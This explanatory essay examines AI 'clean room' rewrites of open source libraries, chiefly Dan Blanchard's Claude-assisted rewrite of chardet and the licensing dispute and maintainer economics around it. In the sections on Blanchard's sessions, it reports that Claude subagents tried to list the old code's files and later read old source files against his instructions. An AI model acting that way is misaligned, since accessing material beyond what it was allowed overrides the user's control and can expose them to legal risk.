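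Commenters repeatedly objected that the process isn't a real clean room, because a model trained on a package has already seen it, and opening a second conversation doesn't change that. The most informative comment came from a Slashdot user who had worked in a real clean room, where the separation was much stricter than using two chatbot sessions. Anyone who had seen the original code, or had even loaded the program into a debugger, could not write any of the clone. A handful of people could examine the original to settle questions of compatibility. They communicated with the programmers only in writing and kept their answers as short as possible, usually yes or no, because everyone expected the memos to end up in court.

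One commenter suggested training the second model on no copyleft code. Another put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $74 million and said that hiring people who had never seen the code would be far cheaper. It certainly would be for one package, but a company could use the same model for thousands. A bigger problem is that a model trained without copyleft code may still have been trained on lodash, which has an MIT licence, in which case it would not be clean for everything Malus sells.

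One Slashdot commenter raised an objection unrelated to training. They described the two agents as compilers, programs that translate code from one language into another. The first turns the source code into a specification, and the second turns the specification back into code. The commenter argued that neither step involves creative thought, so the result is a derivative work. This argument is stronger the more closely the specification follows the original code's structure.

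Many of the sceptics assumed that a rewrite has to come from a clean room to be legal, though NEC's victory over Intel suggests otherwise. One wrote that only clean-room clones are legal by default. Two other commenters were closer to the law. One observed that Microsoft's copyright in Word doesn't make other word processors illegal, and the other noted that the copyright owner has to prove the case. The training data makes that easier, because it could help show that the model had access to the original.

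In a long exchange on Hacker News, one commenter argued that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is in practice three different policies, despite identical wording, depending on whether nobody enforces it, the police enforce it occasionally, or a robot enforces it to the exact mile. The commenter thought a court might finally have to deal with this problem in a case about cheap clean rooms. Another gave the example of American police, who may generally follow a car around town without a warrant but need one to get a phone's location records, which reveal much the same thing for almost nothing.

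This is a good example because it shows judges responding when something becomes easier to do, as PC Gamer and others hoped they would in copyright law. The comparison is limited, though, because the phone cases depend on whether a search is reasonable. That standard gives judges plenty of room to consider how easy surveillance has become, much more than they have under copyright's rule that ideas are free to use.

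A few people looked for ways to respond. One Hacker News commenter proposed that maintainers run the service themselves, publishing their code under the AGPL and selling each company its own version under a private licence. Copyleft authors can already do roughly this by selling separate licences, but it works only as long as the company can't get a rewrite more cheaply elsewhere. On Lemmy, one user asked whether projects should withhold their tests and documentation. Someone replied that this was unnecessary because companies would end up with millions of lines of unsupported code and eventually come back to the originals.

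Some commenters wanted a similar tool for commercial software. They proposed feeding it Windows, Adobe's programs or the PlayStation's system software, and one thought rewriting would be fair if it were allowed in both directions. Another asked how Malus differed from volunteers who study a commercial product and write a free alternative. The answer on Slashdot was that intentions matter. They may matter ethically, but the volunteers rely on the same legal rule as Malus, so an overly broad court ruling against AI rewrites could also apply to free alternatives to commercial programs.

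Few people defended Malus.sh outright. One PieFed commenter liked the tool, arguing that public code is just information and that an AI learns patterns from it as any developer would. Another objected to "parasitic" licences that could force a company to open-source a whole commercial product because of one minor component. People patiently replied to the second that nobody has to use the component, and that anyone who does can comply with the licence.

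Finally, many people expected someone to build Malus.sh in earnest. ThePrimeagen made the best-known prediction of this kind. He said that even if Ayrey and Nolan took the site down, somebody would put it back up and make the money, and that if it worked it would mean the death of open source software. The first part was very likely, since Phalus already offered the same process for free, although its author was not trying to make money. Whether open source would die depends on whether the rewrites are good enough to replace maintained packages and on why volunteers write code.

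A commenter on Lemmy thought ThePrimeagen had misread the project as either a light-hearted joke or a business idea. In the commenter's view, Ayrey and Nolan took the threat seriously enough to risk being sued, so that a court would have to decide. Nolan gave 404 Media a different but compatible reason, which was to make developers think about their own position.

Blanchard, too, told 404 Media he hadn't been sure at first whether Malus was satire, because "someone will probably make that for real eventually". He had released his own AI rewrite of chardet the month before.

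## The chardet rewrite of March 2026

Chardet is a Python library that guesses how text is encoded. Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is a table that matches numbers to characters. Files often include no record of their encoding. For example, a file might begin with the bytes C4 and E3 (in hexadecimal). In GB2312, a Chinese encoding, these two bytes represent 你, the word for "you". In Shift_JIS, a Japanese encoding, C4 is a complete character and E3 is the first half of another. In UTF-8, which most of the web now uses, E3 can't follow C4. A detector can therefore rule out UTF-8 and check whether the rest of the file looks more like ordinary Chinese or Japanese.

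Mark Pilgrim, who also wrote books about Python, released the first version of chardet in 2006. He had translated it from the detector in Mozilla's browser, which goes back to Netscape in the late 1990s. In 2011 he deleted his accounts and repositories and left the public internet. Other volunteers continued to maintain the library, and Dan Blanchard says he has been a maintainer since 2012. He does the work outside a full-time job. Blanchard says chardet is downloaded more than 130 million times a month, largely because requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, relied on it for years. Automated builds probably account for many of these downloads, so the figure is not a count of users.

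### The licence and the standard library

Python comes with a standard library, a set of modules that programmers can use without installing anything else. Chardet was an obvious candidate, but it couldn't be added because its LGPL licence didn't meet the library's requirements. Blanchard told the story to two former colleagues in a podcast interview, elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026). In October 2014 he asked on the project's issue tracker whether the licence could change. In April 2015 Guido van Rossum, who created Python, asked him about adding chardet, because some people wanted the requests package in the standard library and it depended on chardet.

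Somebody reportedly reached Pilgrim, who replied that he couldn't change the licence either, because the Mozilla code he had translated was under the LGPL. Mozilla later moved its own code to a slightly looser licence, but that didn't change the terms of the Python version. Relicensing it would have needed the consent of everyone who owned part of the code. Debian lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard as copyright holders.

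An MIT licence might not have been enough anyway. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source licences, points out that the Python Software Foundation's published guidance names only the Academic Free License and Apache 2.0 as acceptable. Meeker still thinks it would make sense for the foundation to accept MIT.

Blanchard also wanted a faster program. The old one ran dozens of small detectors, called probers, side by side on the same text, and each new language added more. Version 6.0.0, released on 22 February 2026, got 88 percent of his test files right, up from 65 percent in the previous version, but it handled only 11 files a second instead of 55. He had ideas for a better design, but he told elvex he hadn't wanted to do all that work and end up with the same licence.

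### Five days with Claude

He started on 25 February with a list of requirements he had typed on his phone. The new chardet had to keep the name, work with programs written for the old one, contain no GPL or LGPL code, need no other packages and score well on the test files. He gave the list to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used an add-on called superpowers to turn it into a design document and then a detailed plan that began with the tests.

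Claude worked in an empty repository. Blanchard told it not to use GPL or LGPL code or look at the old chardet, and he let it run only version-control commands without his approval. On the first day, a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a job) tried to list the files in the old chardet folder on his computer. He refused that command and the next one it tried. The attempts stopped once he moved the new repository away from the old one.

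Blanchard said Claude wrote and committed the whole detection engine that same day. Later sessions covered work such as speed comparisons and compatibility with the old version. The job took five days. Blanchard directed the design and reviewed and tested the results, but he wrote almost none of the code.

He says he used Claude because a rewrite by hand would have taken months at best, and because he had known the old code for more than a decade, so people would have doubted that anything he typed himself was independent. He admits the second reason is only half convincing, because Claude's output could also draw on the old code. When he later asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it described the probers and their inner workings at length, though it left out several probers, got a formula wrong and invented names for states that have only numbers in the real code. By Phoenix's standards,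 both the specification's author and the programmer were contaminated.

Version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March under the MIT licence. According to chardet's release notes, it got 96.8 percent of 2,179 test files right, 2.3 percentage points more than 6.0.0, and ran 41 times as fast when compiled.

The speed gain is too large to doubt much, but the accuracy gain depends on the test. Chardet's README for version 7.4.0 reports scores of 99.3 percent for that version and only 88.2 percent for 6.0.0 on a larger set of 2,517 files. All these tests are Blanchard's own. The rewrite's early scores may also have been too high, because some of the test texts were in the data used to train its statistical models. Blanchard removed the overlap in 7.4.0 and the score still went up, though he made other improvements in the same release.

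### Pilgrim's objection

On 4 March an account in Pilgrim's name opened an issue titled "No right to relicense this project" on chardet's GitHub page. The account was 15 years old and had hardly been active. Blanchard believes the poster is Pilgrim and says two people have confirmed this.

Pilgrim thanked the maintainers, then argued that anyone who modifies LGPL code and releases the result must keep it under the LGPL. He said it was irrelevant that they called the new version a complete rewrite, because they had "ample exposure" to the old code. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

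Blanchard conceded that he knew the old code well and that the rewrite lacked the separation a clean room provides. But he replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end is code that isn't a derivative work, and he thought he could show by measuring the code that the rewrite wasn't one.

Blanchard has the better legal argument. Exposure to the original code isn't infringement by itself, and Pilgrim pointed to no protected expression in the new program. If exposure were enough, nobody who had maintained a library could legally write a competing one. Simon Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, recalled a comment that it would be absurd if Blanchard's years of volunteering barred him from writing another encoding detector.

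Others sided with Pilgrim. The blog post *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* argues that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to relicense the codebase. He had no right to relicense the old codebase, as he had complained for years. The disagreement is about whether version 7 is still the same codebase.

### What Claude read

In his reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started with "no access to the old source tree". Willison found that the plan in the new repository directed Claude to charsets.py, a file from the old repository that lists encodings and their properties. Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts of all his sessions and published every such case he found.

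| Date | Old files that Claude read | How it came to read them | What it took from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | charsets.py | Blanchard told it to | Which period each encoding belongs to |
| 25 February | create_language_model.py, languages.py | Blanchard told it to | Which languages use which encodings, and which characters can replace others |
| 26 February | \_\_init\_\_.py | Blanchard asked for a speed comparison with old versions | The options that the old functions accept |
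| 27 February | universaldetector.py, \_\_init\_\_.py | Subagents fetched them without being told to | Names, default values and a table of encoding names |

In the summary at the top of his post, Blanchard attributes the exposure to subagents that read old code despite his instructions. But his log shows that he directed Claude to three of the files himself.

Those three files matter least. Blanchard wrote nearly all of them and can license his own work as he likes, and nobody owns the fact that a certain encoding is used for Vietnamese. The file universaldetector.py matters more because it held the old program's central design, some of which came from Mozilla. Claude had all 567 lines in its context while writing code. Blanchard calls this exactly the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid.

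The detection engine was already two days old by the time of the session, which was only about making the new version accept the old one's options. Both facts count in Blanchard's favour. He also points out that Git, the version-control program, attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him. This is weaker evidence, because Git normally attributes a line to whoever last changed it, so a maintainer who renames a variable in one of Pilgrim's lines is credited with the whole line. Blanchard's own changes to an LGPL file may also be part of a derivative work.

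### Similarity and structure

Blanchard's main measurements came from JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that compares the sequence of elements in code, ignoring layout and variable names. The highest similarity between 7.0.0 and 6.0.0 was 1.3 percent, and the average 0.04 percent. JPlag found three matches. One was between two lists of imported modules, another was the usual code for setting up a command-line tool, and the third occurred because JPlag misidentified a list of language codes as a series of settings. Neighbouring versions of the old chardet mostly scored above 80 percent.

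A low similarity score doesn't show whether code is derivative, though. In *The relicensing of chardet*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Jonathan Corbet (2026) imagined an AI model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be low, but the Lisp version would still be derivative, like a translated novel. Blanchard says Pilgrim's first version of chardet was itself basically a line-by-line translation of Mozilla's code, which is why it had to keep the LGPL.

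A low average similarity can hide copied code. In Blanchard's table, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 were only 3.3 percent similar on average because 6.0.0 added a great deal of new material. But 6.0.0 still contained the old detection code unchanged, and Blanchard himself says it was a derivative work. The maximum similarity is the better measure, and for that pair it was 80 percent. The rewrite's maximum of 1.3 percent makes it very unlikely that any substantial part of the old code survived word for word, but it doesn't rule out a thorough paraphrase.

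To decide whether a new program infringes an older one's copyright, American courts use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court breaks the older program into levels, from its general design to its individual routines. It then removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates. Finally, it compares what is left with the new program. The structure of the two versions of chardet therefore matters more than the wording of their code.

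The old chardet passed each byte to many probers. Each prober tracked its position in the text and its confidence level, and chardet returned the result with the highest confidence. Chardet 7 sends the text through 12 stages in a fixed order, and each stage either gives an answer or rules out some encodings. To test the bytes C4 and E3, the old version checked them one at a time against hand-written tables of permitted sequences. The new version uses Python to decode the text in each encoding and drops the encodings that fail. It then scores the rest by how often each pair of bytes appears in real text. Chardet 7 has about 4,000 lines of Python, while 6.0.0 had about 10,600, plus some 280,000 lines of generated tables.

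This is much better evidence than the JPlag score. A Lisp translation would have kept the probers.

A second tool, Copydetect, found two more substantial overlaps between universaldetector.py and its replacement. Both count null bytes to recognise the UTF-16 encoding, and both contain a table of interchangeable encodings. Blanchard argues that a court would filter out both overlaps because counting null bytes is the natural way to recognise UTF-16 and the table is a list of facts. He also compared chardet with detectors built by Google, IBM and a Firefox developer. All of them check for the same markers first, then rule out impossible encodings and use statistics on the rest.

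Blanchard chose the tools and made the comparisons himself, so his opponents had good reason to check them, and they could do so because both versions are public. On 27 March Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said he saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, "including Mark Pilgrim", had identified any protected expression that survived from earlier versions. Fontana added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself.

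Fontana's comment was informal, he said it wasn't legal advice, and it reports what others had failed to find. It still matters because he helped write the licences that rewrites like this one threaten. Meeker thinks he is probably right about the copyright question.

Blanchard overstates his case in one place, where he writes that clean-room rewrites with far more overlap, the IBM BIOS clones, "have been upheld". No court ever ruled on the clones, though his argument doesn't depend on them.

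### Why the name mattered

Corbet thought there would have been much less fuss if Blanchard had published the same code as a new module called, say, "detectchar". People could then have switched to it or ignored it. Because he kept the name, a project set to use the newest chardet got a completely different program under a different licence the next time it updated.

Luka Kladaric made the sharpest version of this complaint in ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. In his view, truly independent code deserves its own identity, even if that makes switching harder for users. Kladaric argued that Blanchard kept the name because "the value is in the name", along with the trust it had built up and the thousands of projects that already depend on it. He also saw a contradiction in calling the code independent while releasing it as the next version of the project it was supposedly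 independent from.

Blanchard accepts that a new name would have avoided most of the dispute. He kept the old one because he wanted every user to get the faster version without doing anything. With a new name, he would have had to mark the old package as obsolete, warn everyone who installed it and wait for them to switch, which some never would have. He adds that a large speed gain in such a common package could save a measurable amount of energy, though nobody seems to have measured it.

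The name has little to do with whether chardet 7 infringes Pilgrim's copyright. Trademark law governs names, and Meeker suggests that Blanchard may effectively control this one, since he has done as much as anyone to build the reputation chardet has in 2026. But the contradiction Kladaric points out is real, though not a legal one. Users trusted the name because of the old code's record, which is little evidence of the quality of a program that Claude wrote in five days.

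The quarrel became vicious. Kladaric counted 242 comments on the issue, including offers to pay for lawsuits and comparisons of Blanchard to a sex offender. Blanchard told elvex that someone had proposed a register of programmers who violate licences, so that nobody would hire them. He says he has never earned anything from chardet and has no plans to. That makes him an unusual target for complaints about companies exploiting volunteers, though companies that avoided LGPL code can now use his work.

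### Ronacher, Perens and Meeker

Blanchard's rewrite mattered to people who had never heard of chardet because others could copy the method. Python developer Armin Ronacher (2026) welcomed the rewrite in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, though he admits to being "very biased" because he had wanted chardet under a different licence for years and dislikes the GPL's restrictions. His title refers to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. He considers chardet an easier case because if you throw all the code away and start again, "it's a new ship" that only carries the old name.

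Ronacher's more interesting point is that copyleft depends on friction, the nuisance of rewriting a program, as well as on copyright. He had already begun rewriting one GPL library himself. He noticed that people's principles may depend on whose code it is. The software company Vercel happily used AI to rewrite bash, a GPL program for typing commands, but was upset when someone did the same to its own Next.js. Ronacher expected few of these fights to reach court, because both sides would be afraid of the precedent. (He got some details wrong. He wrote that Blanchard had pointed Claude only at the old interface and tests, which the log disproves.)

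Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, told The Register that the economics of software development were "dead, gone, over, kaput!" and compared the moment to the arrival of the printing press. On GitHub, he did not recommend rejecting an AI-written program over legal risk if someone had verified that it was dissimilar to other works. He described AI as a blender that mixes human knowledge until no single source is recognisable.

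The blender comparison fits this case poorly, because Claude had a 567-line file from the old program open while it worked. Perens's advice also relies on the kind of similarity check that Corbet's Lisp example calls into question. The chardet rewrite provides little evidence about the economics of software, because nobody was selling chardet. It does show that one experienced person with a coding agent can replace a widely used library in a week, if that person already knows the problem thoroughly and has thousands of test files.

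Meeker is calmer. She thinks copyleft was already in slow decline, and that a rewrite done only to escape it is usually not worth it. The company ends up with a separate version that costs more to maintain than compliance would have, and few others will trust it. Chardet avoided this problem because the person who rewrote it was already the maintainer everyone relied on.

She is more worried that copyright lasts so long that authors who left a project years ago, and eventually their heirs, can still object to what its current maintainers do. Hardly anyone else raised this concern. She sees Pilgrim's return as an early example. It isn't a perfect one, since Pilgrim is alive and was defending the licence he had released the code under, but the problem will grow as the first generation of open source authors dies.

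### The change to 0BSD and the months since

According to Blanchard, Fontana had also asked on the issue tracker how much of the new code a person had written, and the answer was almost none. American courts have so far required a human author for copyright. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) had already argued on 5 March that the MIT licence might be moot, because Blanchard might own nothing to license.

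On 24 March Blanchard switched to 0BSD, a permissive licence that doesn't require attribution, and applied it to all earlier releases of version 7 too. Anyone may now use the code without conditions if he owns it, and the result is much the same if nobody does. Meeker calls the licence change a red herring as far as Pilgrim's complaint is concerned, and she is right. If the new code contains any of Pilgrim's protected expression, Blanchard has no more right to give it away under 0BSD than he had under MIT.

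No lawsuit seems to have followed. Corbet had expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. Pilgrim still has time to sue, since American law generally gives copyright owners three years. Bradley Kuhn is leading an analysis of the case at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft licences. He promised to publish the results but warned that the analysis would take a long time, and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer in the meantime.

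At least one user dropped chardet. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Audrey Feldroy (2026) describes removing it from binaryornot, a package that tells text files from other files. This also removed it from Cookiecutter, a popular tool for starting new projects, which depends on binaryornot. Feldroy wanted to respect Pilgrim, the current maintainers, and the people further down the dependency chain, and said the removal was only "for now". Feldroy replaced chardet with a small classifier generated with a machine-learning library, and the classifier's first version made mistakes. Nobody seems to have counted how many other projects dropped chardet or stayed on version 6.

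Chardet is being developed more actively than it had been for years. In April the project fixed a crash that affected about 2 percent of all possible two-byte inputs, and by 14 August it had reached version 7.6.0. According to its documentation, chardet is now 99.7 percent accurate on 3,138 files and runs at 315 times the speed of 6.0.0. It is still not part of Python's standard library. Blanchard has restored Pilgrim's lost early commits to the repository, so anyone can compare the old code with the new. Other programmers have also sent in fixes, and most of their fixes, like most of Blanchard's, carry the note "via Claude".

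## What maintainers stand to lose: credit, income and contributors

Nobody lost money over chardet, because Blanchard has never earned any from it and Pilgrim left the project in 2011. Maintainers of other packages have more to lose. A clone drops the author's name, so they could lose credit and the jobs or sponsorship that a reputation brings. Those who sell licences or support could also lose customers. If those rewards shrink, people might stop contributing to shared packages.

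There is very little direct evidence for any of this. Malus had earned only hundreds of dollars by April, and a company that clones a package with its own coding agent has no reason to announce it. Most of the research is about AI use in general, which can hurt maintainers without any cloning.

### Nolan's exploitation argument

Nolan thinks maintainers were losing long before AI could rewrite their code. He told 404 Media that developers keep saying open source has won because 80 or 90 percent of applications rely on it. He thinks those applications rely on "wholesale exploitation" of people who "convince themselves that they're winning because Google uses them". He also accused developers of treating an open source licence as proof of good ethics, even if their code ends up in weapons or a friend is stranded when a chief technology officer stops supporting a library.

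If he is right, a clone takes little that companies weren't taking already. Surveys support part of his argument. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers with money from business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* gives the main result in its title. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* divides the unpaid group into the 44 percent of respondents who would appreciate money and the 16 percent who didn't want any.

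The 60 percent figure depends on how the question was asked, because respondents had to choose one description of themselves, such as "unpaid hobbyist". When they could select several sources of income, only 47 percent said they received nothing. The sample may also be better paid than maintainers in general, since 19 percent of respondents got money from Tidelift.

A German public fund ran a slightly larger survey in spring 2024. Swillus (2024), in *What open source maintainers shared with us*, reports that 33 percent of the 536 respondents earned nothing from maintenance but wanted to, and about 30 percent earned some money but not enough to live on. The fund was designing a paid fellowship at the time, so people who wanted money had more reason to answer.

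Newer surveys don't replace these two. F-Droid's *Exploring Sustainable Funding for Free Software* (2026) had 84 responses, only 27 of them from current or former maintainers. The Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) is larger but covers users of the software, more than 700 of them. The best figures on pay are therefore more than two years old and predate cheap clones.

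Nolan's picture also leaves out a lot of paid work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly as their employees' time. Volunteers and salaried engineers often work on the same project.

The usual reply to Nolan is that volunteers knowingly chose their licence. The MIT licence explicitly lets companies use the code in closed products without paying, and volunteers who dislike that can choose the GPL instead. In a Hacker News thread about the FOSDEM talk *FOSS in times of war, scarcity and (adversarial) AI*, one commenter called it hypocritical to complain about how others use free software. The commenter described free software as a gift and said people should give gifts "without obligation or expectation". Another user replied that for most people free software is a way to work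 together, share what they've built "and get something back".

Maintainers chose their licence terms, which is a good answer to the complaint about pay, at least for permissive licences. It is a poor defence of clones, because a company that relies on those terms has to keep to them. Developers who chose the MIT licence agreed to unpaid use on condition of attribution, which a clone removes, and those who chose the GPL never agreed to closed use.

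A licence also doesn't oblige anyone to keep working. Companies and governments widely use libxml2, a 25-year-old library for reading XML files, but few of the organisations that rely on it help to sustain it. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how the library's maintainer eventually refused to handle security flaws under embargo, the custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Nolan's word "exploitation" fits better here, because companies came to expect urgent unpaid labour on top of the free code, though the maintainer was free to refuse it.

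People have long tried to fix this through licences. LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 5, 2026* lists a talk on the history of attempts to close licence loopholes, "The exploitation paradox in open source", by Richard Fontana, the GPL co-author who later commented on chardet. Clones make that approach harder, because a company that doesn't need the licence can ignore its conditions.

### Credit

Most authors have little reputation to lose to a clone. Attribution brings them little publicity, because their names sit in a notices file that hardly anyone opens and most projects have no audience. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.32 million of GitHub's roughly 125 million repositories have ever received a star, the site's version of a like. They also counted 840,419 JavaScript projects published as packages, and fewer than half that number had ever been a dependency of anything.

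Other maintainers build their reputation mainly through the project's own pages, where users see who wrote the package, report bugs and ask questions. Some of those users later hire the author. Suppose a company replaces datefix, the imaginary date converter, with a clone. Its programmers no longer visit the volunteer's page or add to the download count, and datefix is no longer among the dependencies the company considers sponsoring. One company hardly matters, but if a thousand did this, datefix would look abandoned even though its design was widely used.

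A volunteer whose project was cloned probably wouldn't find out. Someone who suspects ordinary copying can search for their own wording or run a similarity checker of the kind Blanchard used on chardet. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), one of the few studies about clones, examines rewrites of six GPL or AGPL projects by an agent that worked from the original source. It suggests that maintainers can't count on the standard tools to reveal clones, because a rewrite can get a low similarity score without being independent. Most clones will also be in closed products, where maintainers can't run any tool.

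Authors can also lose recognition to AI when nobody clones their software. Koren and colleagues point out that when a coding agent chooses and installs the packages, the programmer may not know which ones the program uses. Even if the agent keeps the licence notice, nobody learns the author's name. This probably affects far more maintainers than cloning does, since programmers let agents pick dependencies far more often than they order clones.

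Clones take credit away from maintainers by design, but no maintainer seems to have reported losing a job or a sponsor as a result.

### Licence sales and the cost of upkeep

Maintainers who publish under the GPL or AGPL and sell private licences face the most direct threat to their income, because a lawful clone makes those licences unnecessary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls AI a "Copyleft-Laundering Machine" for this reason and argues that rules for future software can't depend on share-alike conditions.

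Few maintainers seem to make a living from licence sales. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that, in the 2024 Tidelift survey, 25 percent of maintainers received donations, 24 percent did the work as part of a salaried job, and only 5 percent had direct payments or donations from other companies. Losing licence sales would be serious for the minority who have them, some of whom run businesses on the income.

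But a customer will leave only if the clone can do the package's job for years, and McQuaid, the Homebrew developer, told 404 Media that it can't. He described open source as "an ongoing relationship" in which users get security patches, bug fixes, adaptation to new platforms and the judgement that maintainers build up over years of sorting through problems. The buyer of a clone, he said, gets a copy that nobody understands or checks for flaws. He called it "technical debt", programmers' term for a shortcut that creates more work later.

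In *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, the salesman in the Malus act describes a programmer called away from a Christmas ham because someone has found a serious flaw in a dependency. If the programmer is lucky, he says, the maintainer has already released a fix. A programmer using a clone would face the same emergency without a maintainer to fix the flaw.

Rough figures illustrate McQuaid's point. At Malus's price, a clone of lodash costs about $14. The cost of upkeep can be estimated from the $275,000 salary that Tailwind Labs, the company behind a popular web design tool, offered an engineer to maintain its open source projects. That is about $132 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year.

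| Time spent on upkeep | Cost per year | Compared with the $14 clone |
|---|---|---|
| One hour a month | $1,600 | 113 times |
| One hour a week | $6,900 | 491 times |
| Ten hours a week | $69,000 | 4,911 times |

The hours are guesses, but ten a week is a plausible upper end for a volunteer, since 78 percent of the unpaid hobbyists in Tidelift's survey spent ten hours a week or less on maintenance. The wage is high, but even at a quarter of it, one hour a month comes to about $400 a year, or 28 times the price of the clone.

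Cloning an MIT-licensed package is a bad deal for a company, because it takes on hundreds or thousands of dollars of work a year that the maintainer was doing for free. The exception is a package like left-pad, which is so small and finished that it needs almost no upkeep, though such packages are also the easiest to write from scratch.

The calculation is different for copyleft software. Suppose the volunteer published datefix under the GPL and sells private licences at $5,000 a year. If a clone needs an hour of upkeep a week, the company is better off paying the volunteer. If it needs an hour a month, the clone saves the company about $3,400 a year. The volunteer's income therefore depends on how much upkeep a clone needs, and coding agents are reducing that amount.

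### How far agents lower the cost

Agents already do much of this work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In May the programmer apenwarr (2026) wrote in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* that AI was finding bugs and writing fixes faster than people could review them, and proposed using more AI to address the shortage of reviewers.

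*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open source projects before and after they adopted AI. After an initial burst, the average number of source-code commits (saved changes) fell from 13.4 to 4.7 a month. Over the same period, the projects went from closing 40 reported issues for every 100 opened to closing about 96. There was no sign of a broad decline in code quality. These were mostly quiet projects, with a median of about two commits a month before adopting AI, so they are a fair guide to the small packages a company might clone. However, the results are about people maintaining their own projects, who usually know the code.

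Security scanners look up packages by name, so a company using a clone of lodash under another name won't get warnings about lodash, even if the clone inherited the same flaw through the specification. The easiest repair would be to let an agent read the original project's fix and adapt it, but the agent would then have read the original's code, and the company would lose the clean-room separation it paid for.

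The company could instead buy a fresh clone after every release. Twelve new lodash clones a year would cost $168, far less than any of the costs in the table. This is the best answer to McQuaid, because the clone would no longer be a snapshot. But each new version would need testing, since a rewrite can introduce mistakes that the previous one didn't have. More importantly, the company would still depend on the maintainer whose name and license terms it had removed, and the improvements would stop if that maintainer gave up.

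Writing the fix is also only part of the work. Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort* points out that almost nobody builds dependencies from source, so a patch is of little use until someone publishes a patched version where companies' tools will find it. Chainguard sells maintained versions of open source software, so it has an interest in stressing this, but the point is true. However, a large company with its own build system can do that work for a private copy, and an agent can do much of it.

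McQuaid's argument is therefore strong when a customer buys a clone and doesn't maintain it. It is weaker when a company has good tests, its own agents and a programmer who checks the agents' work, at least for small, stable packages. For a database or a browser engine, the work would still take thousands of hours.

### Tailwind

Tailwind Labs suffered the best-documented loss of income, which was unrelated to clones. The company develops Tailwind CSS, a free, MIT-licensed framework for controlling how web pages look. It paid for that work by selling related products such as Tailwind Plus, which developers found out about from the online documentation.

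Coding assistants broke this arrangement. Developers who once searched the web for a Tailwind command and saw the advertisement in the documentation can now ask an assistant in their code editor. In a January 2026 GitHub comment that Willison quoted, the founder, Adam Wathan, wrote that traffic to the documentation was down about 40 percent from early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%", even though Tailwind was "growing faster than it ever has". He had just laid off three of his four engineers.

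According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, Tailwind was left with three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, and Wathan had calculated over the holidays that the money would last about six months. The comment came in an argument over a proposal to publish the documentation in a form that AI models could read more easily, which Wathan refused. In his view, each question an AI answered meant one less visit from a possible customer, so making the free product easier to use would have made it harder to fund.

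The figures come from Wathan, who was well placed to know them, but he may be overstating how much the lost visits hurt revenue. If traffic fell by 40 percent and revenue by 80 percent, the remaining visitors must also have been spending much less. One likely reason is that Tailwind mostly sold website templates, and an AI model can now produce a decent one on request. Tailwind would then be losing sales to AI output, which is closer to what people fear from clones, although nobody had copied its code or removed its licence.

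Several AI companies then began sponsoring Tailwind, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026). On 9 September, the online-shop company Shopify announced that it was buying Tailwind Labs for an undisclosed sum. Wathan wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the framework was installed more than 110 million times a week. He promised that it would keep its MIT licence and that the same team would maintain it. The paid products closed to new customers.

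Tailwind's free software outlasted the business that had funded it. The rescue worked because large companies knew they relied on Tailwind. A volunteer whose package is installed as a dependency of a dependency can't expect similar help from a company like Shopify.

### The Koren model

Koren and colleagues used Tailwind as an example in a broader economic argument about "vibe coding", by which they mean letting an AI agent build software, including choosing the packages, with little or no manual programming. The claim in their paper's title, that vibe coding kills open source, follows from the assumptions of their mathematical model.

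In the model, a developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be. If it turns out well enough, the developer publishes it, which costs more time for documentation and maintenance. Users then choose among the published packages, and each either works with the chosen package directly or goes through an AI agent. AI makes new software cheaper to write, because existing packages become easier to build on, and that encourages developers. But only direct users reward the developer, whether with money, reputation or job offers. If *v* is the share of users who go through AI, the reward per user is

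new reward = old reward × (1 − *v*).

The number of published packages falls in proportion to the reward, so in the paper's main example, where *v* is 0.7, both fall by 70 percent. AI lowers the cost of writing software by only about 12 percent, far too little to make up for this. The reward could fall by no more than about 11 percent without reducing the number of developers. With the same values, the paper's formulas give a drop of about 74 percent in the number of developers writing packages, 5 percent in average quality and 36 percent in the benefit to users.

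The result reverses if developers use AI but everyone else still visits the projects directly. The reward then stays the same, about 16 percent more developers write packages, and the number published doesn't change. The pessimistic result depends almost entirely on the assumption that people who use projects through AI give the maintainer nothing.

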